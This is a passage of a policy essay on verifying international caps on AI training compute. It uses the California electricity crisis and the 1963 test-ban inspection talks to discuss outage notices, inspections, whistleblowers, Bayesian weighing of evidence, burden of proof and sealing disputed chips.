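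### The rules that followed

Before FERC's first study, generating companies hadn't systematically reported outages to the grid operator. The operator began collecting this information in 2001, which would at least give later investigators a baseline.

On 19 June 2001, FERC ordered generators to offer all their available power at no more than $92 per megawatt-hour. Until then, an owner could decline to bid, and the grid operator had to work out why. Under the new rule, owners needed a valid reason not to offer a plant's power. Blackouts almost stopped, even though demand is normally highest in summer. The CPUC and the California Parties regard this as strong evidence that the companies had been withholding power. The timing is suggestive, but the order also capped prices, so nobody can tell from the timing alone how much of the drop in blackouts came from the requirement to offer power.

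FERC also told GAO that it would monitor the number, type and duration of outages together with the companies' bids. A company that withheld power to raise prices would risk losing its right to charge market rates. Reliant's settlement required independent audits of its future outages.

In 2002, a California law known as SB 39XX gave the state power to monitor outages as they happened, regulate planned shutdowns, review unplanned ones and penalise companies that broke the new rules. The CPUC planned to enforce it with plant inspections, audits of maintenance records and analysis of each plant's performance. Inspectors can use performance statistics to choose which plants to visit, and maintenance records to check whether a fault they find is new.

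### What a data centre should have to prove

A developer that blames a shortfall on an outage should have given notice when the chips stopped and again when they were ready to run. The second notice is easy to overlook. The CPUC describes a generating unit that, according to the plant's log, was ready on the evening of 26 January 2001. Its owner didn't tell the grid operator until almost 45 hours later, during a continuous emergency. In a hall of 10,000 chips, the same delay would leave about 450,000 chip-hours that the developer could use for other work while claiming that a real but finished repair was still under way. At 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, as in the earlier example, that is roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

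The notice should name the fault, the affected chips and what those chips can still do. In December 2000, one company refused to start three units totaling 580 MW unless the grid operator guaranteed a price. Minutes later, the company called back to say that pollution limits made the units unavailable. The limits may have been genuine, but the grid operator had reason to doubt an explanation the company gave only after arguing about money. A compute verifier should likewise look more closely when an explanation changes.

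The form should also let a developer say that it chose to switch its chips off. Generators in California could decline an instruction for "economic considerations", and they did so 262 times between 18 January and 16 February 2001. The CPUC found these refusals unreasonable, but investigators could at least tell from the stated reason that the plants weren't broken. If a cap allows chips to sit idle, a developer that can report idling them without a penalty has less reason to invent a fault.

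Repair records should show that the work happened and why it had to happen then. Knowing what the operator had postponed can help explain the timing. Some plants that closed in April 2001 had put off maintenance during the winter shortages, and a plant at Huntington Beach shut down months late, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). An honest data centre operator should be able to point to earlier warnings, a scheduled date or a reason the repair couldn't wait. The verifier should receive copies of the records as staff write them. The California Parties got many of their records only years later, through litigation, and accused some sellers of destroying documents.

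The last requirement is an unannounced test during the outage. Two units at Dynegy's El Segundo plant were listed as forced out of service from 18 November to 4 December 2000. On 4 December, the grid operator interrupted nearly 1,500 MW of demand. A CPUC inspector arrived the next day and reported no mechanical, staffing or safety problem, but the units were already starting up, so it was too late to test whether they would have run on 4 December.

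At a data centre, the inspector should arrive within hours of the notice, choose some of the listed chips and ask the staff to start them. Chips on standby start much faster than a steam plant, so a long warm-up is rarely a good excuse. If the chips don't run, the inspector should return after the reported repair, because the CPUC warns that a one-day inspection can't establish that an outage was justified. If a fault really kept the chips off, it should be fixed by the second visit, and the faulty part should be available to examine.

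## Reaching a finding on ambiguous evidence

Even after a prompt inspection, a verifier may have only some chips that won't start and a fault log with gaps, without proof of what happened the week before. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in early 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore asked for seven inspections a year at the sites of unexplained events, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

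### Three inspections or seven

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about military strategy, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had already lowered its number from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten. By April the West was asking for seven, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister reproduced by the Department of State (1963).

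Some of that reduction followed better data. By August 1962, American researchers expected only 10 to 15 sizeable unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical arguments over a comprehensive test ban. Suppose there were 12 events, one of them was a secret test, and the inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would give them a 25% chance of visiting the right site, and seven would give them a 58% chance. If four of the 12 were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 75% with three inspections and 99% with seven. The choice of quota therefore mattered most if a single undetected test was dangerous.

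Khrushchev worried that inspectors would spy. To address this, Wiesner suggested in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the United States could accept an average of three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union, plus a separate quota of two for the Kuriles. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, which were remote and had few military secrets. Each quota would run for five years, with a limit on how much inspectors could use in any one year. A compute agreement could similarly allow many inspections at commercial data centres and few at sites that also do military work, although this would give a cheat a reason to use the military sites.

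The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the United Nations record of the Geneva conference shows they were still arguing about what counted as one. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, and more than 1,500 took place over the next three decades.

In 1959, a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the real number was about zero, and by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard that Washington had wanted in 1963. But a senator later pointed out, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, that the American position on inspections had not changed despite enormous advances in seismology. The parties to a compute cap will also start with poor data on how often honest developers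 have unexplained shortfalls, so they should agree in advance on when to revise the number of inspections.

### From a request for clarification to a pause

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The operator of a site with 100,000 chips might say, for example, that 10,000 of them, all in one hall, were dead for all of last month.

The verifier first asks the developer for clarification, for example about when the chips failed, who diagnosed them and why nobody has replaced them. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of arms control, in which experts from each side discuss ambiguities before either side makes an accusation. A commission could also settle recurring technical questions, such as which MFU to assume so that slow but honest developers don't look guilty. A commission depends on goodwill, though, and a developer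 that wants to gain time can keep answering questions for months. A deadline for each answer would help.

If the answers don't resolve the matter, the verifier opens a focused investigation of the suspicious hall. It uses its usual methods but tests more chips, re-runs more jobs and interviews more staff than it could everywhere. The IAEA does something similar when it responds to an unclear result by having a plant's whole stock measured again. Baker and colleagues add that the cost and disruption of such an investigation give developers a reason to keep their records in order.

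The next step is more intrusive access. A compliance test that normally outputs only "yes" or "no" could output more detail, and people could read declarations that only software had checked before. The developer's own employees would read them first, and the verifier might eventually read the code itself. If the developer claims that chips are dead, I expect code to be much less useful than access to the racks and the supplier's repair records, so the verifier should choose access that fits the claim.

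In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, switching off all 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. A full shutdown would stop any violation on those chips, but not at a secret site, and it couldn't undo last month's work. Switching off only the 10,000 supposedly dead chips would cost an honest developer almost nothing.

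Finally, the other parties could impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability. This is meant to deter developers from splitting a serious violation into several ambiguous ones. Suppose a developer spreads a secret project over five sites, and the evidence at each suggests a 25% chance of evasion. If the parties punish only cases above 50%, the developer receives no penalty. If they impose a quarter of the penalty for each site, the total is 1.25 full penalties. But if the 25% estimate is accurate, three out of four developers given a partial penalty are innocent.

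### What staff and intelligence agencies can reveal

Meters and chip tests can show whether a machine ran, but they rarely show why it stopped. In the Enron case, it took a recorded telephone call to show that the decision to stop a plant came before the excuse. A verifier of a compute cap would look for similar evidence of intent from people who work at the site.

A whistleblower might report an order to list working chips as dead. The developer may be watching its staff and their computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the verifier. If all visits are the same length, the developer can't tell who reported something. An employee could also check the developer's declarations there, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. A technician who knows nothing about a secret project could still notice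 that a rack of chips listed as dead was running last Tuesday.

Rewards and offers of asylum could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when the verifier can confirm the claim independently. That protects honest developers, but a truthful witness may go unpaid when other evidence is scarce.

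If nobody reports a hidden job, the verifier learns little. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody would report one if it existed, and nobody makes false reports. The lack of a report would then lower the probability of a hidden job only from 5% to about 3.6%.

Interviews can help even with people who don't intend to reveal anything. The verifier could ask several technicians separately when the hall stopped, who found the fault and what they tried first. Different answers may expose an invented story, but honest people also misremember dates, and accomplices can rehearse. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews at neutral sites with guarantees of safety, and think interviews and whistleblower programmes could both be ready in less than a year. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors on site alongside the staff,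 so that the inspectors could see that a hall had stopped instead of asking about it a month later.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. The proposal is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has ever used this power, possibly because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. That would also make it a poor way to resolve a routine discrepancy.

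Intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation, and might intercept the order to start a secret job. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. But other countries can't easily check secret evidence, so a government that won't reveal its source is asking for their trust. Countries with weak agencies would have to rely on a stronger country whose interests matched theirs.

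Automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and those for Google's first Gemini models list 1,254. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a job was for. Technicians and suppliers should remain useful witnesses for longer.

### How much two pieces of evidence prove

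The verifier now has to combine evidence of different kinds. Bayes' rule is a way of doing this:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the developer is hiding work than if it isn't. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 5% of unexplained shortfalls come from hidden use, so the odds of hidden use are 1 to 19. The verifier then finds that the 10,000 supposedly dead chips recorded no error codes before they failed. It estimates that this would happen in 60% of cases of hidden use and 10% of innocent cases, a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds rise to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. Next, the verifier's own meter shows the hall drawing more power than it should with those chips dead. That would happen in 50% of cases of hidden use and 5% of innocent cases, a ratio of 10. The odds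 rise to 60 to 19, a probability of 76%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 4,000 shortfalls.

| Evidence so far | Hidden use | Innocent | Chance of hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained shortfall | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| No error codes before the failures | 120 | 380 | 24% |
| Unexplained power on the verifier's meter | 60 | 19 | 76% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the developer is guilty and when it is not. Suppose the second item is a lack of repair tickets instead of a meter reading. Taken alone, missing tickets might also be ten times more likely under hidden use. But if the operator's software opens a ticket whenever an error code appears in its log, a logging fault that deletes the codes will also prevent the tickets. The missing tickets then add no new evidence, and the chance of hidden use stays at 24%.

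The overlap may be only partial, for instance because technicians open some tickets by hand. Among developers with no error codes, tickets might be missing for 75% of those with hidden use and 50% of the innocent ones. That would leave 90 developers with hidden use and 190 innocent ones, a 32% chance of hidden use. A verifier that still multiplied the odds by ten would report 76%.

Treating related evidence as independent can also clear a guilty developer. A fault log, a repair summary and a monthly availability report may all support the developer's account, but if they all come from one log, falsifying that log would corrupt all three. Before combining the evidence, the verifier should trace each item back to the instrument or person that first recorded it.

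The estimated chance of hidden use also depends heavily on how likely it seemed before the evidence came in. With the same two independent items, a starting figure of 1% rises to 38%, and one of 20% rises to 94%. Nobody knows the right starting figure for compute caps, and rival governments are unlikely to agree on one. A commission could instead report that the evidence is about 60 times more likely if there is hidden use than if there is none, and let each government apply its own starting figure. Governments might accept that more easily than a single probability of guilt, though they could still dispute the factor of 60.

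Local circumstances should affect the starting figure too. Kennedy told Khrushchev that an unidentified tremor in an area that rarely had earthquakes would be "a highly suspicious event". By the same reasoning, 10,000 unexplained dead chips are more suspicious in a mature cluster with a reliable power supply than in a new one that doesn't have its substation yet.

### Who has to prove what

Some cases will remain unresolved, because an account can reliably detect only losses of more than about 3.3 standard errors and witnesses may contradict one another. The parties therefore need a rule for deciding cases where neither side can prove its claim.

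Either the developer must prove that it was unable to use the chips, or the verifier must prove evasion. To compare these options, take the same 4,000 shortfalls before any further investigation. Suppose honest developers can prove inability 90% of the time, and guilty ones can fake the proof 10% of the time. Suppose the verifier can prove evasion in 40% of the guilty cases and wrongly appears to prove it in 0.5% of the innocent ones.

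| Rule | False accusations | Violations caught | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove inability | 380 | 180 | 20 |
| Verifier must prove evasion | 19 | 80 | 120 |

Placing the burden of proof on the developer catches 100 more violations but leads to 361 more false accusations. It is the better rule only if missing a violation is more than 3.6 times as bad as accusing an honest developer. That may be true for a secret training run that could produce a dangerous system, but probably not for a company that went slightly over its share of research compute. Under this rule, about two-thirds of the accused would be innocent, and a government that was repeatedly falsely accused might leave the agreement.

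If better records let honest developers prove inability in 97% of cases, the first rule would produce 114 false accusations instead of 380. Catching the extra 100 violations would then mean only 95 extra false accusations, or about one per violation. Putting the burden of proof on developers would be unfair before they had the meters, outside copies of logs and dated fault reports needed to meet it.

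If the verifier bears the burden of proof, developers have an incentive to lose records and answer slowly, because both make evasion harder to prove. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. A possible compromise is to require the developer to produce the records it agreed to keep and admit inspectors on time, or pay a fixed penalty. Once the developer had met these requirements, the verifier would have to prove evasion. A developer with a real but badly documented fault would then be guilty only of bad record-keeping, a much less serious charge than running a secret project.

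### Sealing chips that supposedly can't run

The parties may be able to settle the dispute over the 10,000 chips by having the verifier seal them, without deciding whether they work. If the chips are dead, the developer loses little. If they work, the seal removes up to 7.2 million chip-hours a month, enough for a hidden job of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the efficiency used in earlier examples. In either case, the developer can agree to the seal without admitting anything.

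The right remedy depends on why the chips are idle. Chips that have failed beyond repair can leave the site for good, after the verifier has checked their serial numbers and tested a sample. Chips waiting for electricity can stay in their racks behind tamper-evident seals, which the two sides remove together when the power arrives. For chips under repair and hot spares, which technicians need to reach quickly, a meter and a camera that both sides trust would be better than seals, with an alarm if the chips start drawing power without notice.

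Sealing broken chips doesn't help if the chips were busy but inefficient, because then there are none to seal. It also doesn't explain a past shortfall or undo a finished job. A developer could also hand over broken chips from elsewhere and keep the working ones, so the verifier has to identify the chips before sealing them.

A developer's refusal to have its chips sealed is evidence of evasion, but it is weaker evidence if innocent developers would often refuse too. Suppose 80% of guilty developers and 20% of innocent ones would refuse. A refusal would then raise the probability of evasion from 24% to 56%. If half of the innocent developers would refuse, because they expected to need the chips soon or feared what inspectors might see, the probability would rise to only 34%.

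The fear of exposure can be reasonable. War on the Rocks warns that chip availability and outage patterns may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and that an inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute. An honest developer's best proof that it can't use its chips is a detailed record of its weaknesses. A state short of electrical transformers may therefore accept a rival's suspicion rather than reveal exactly which ones it lacks.

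Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make checks credible without making states or companies give up their secrets. War on the Rocks calls for monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It describes this approach as unproven against a determined state. Records that seem harmless today could also become harmful years later if better AI analysis can extract more from them.

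Sealing exposes less than a full investigation because the verifier learns how many chips are out of use and where they are, but doesn't need to see the repair history, power contracts or code. The agreement could therefore let the developer choose what to do with each block of disputed chips. The developer could open its records and keep the chips available, or keep the records closed and let the verifier seal the chips until the developer is ready to account for them.
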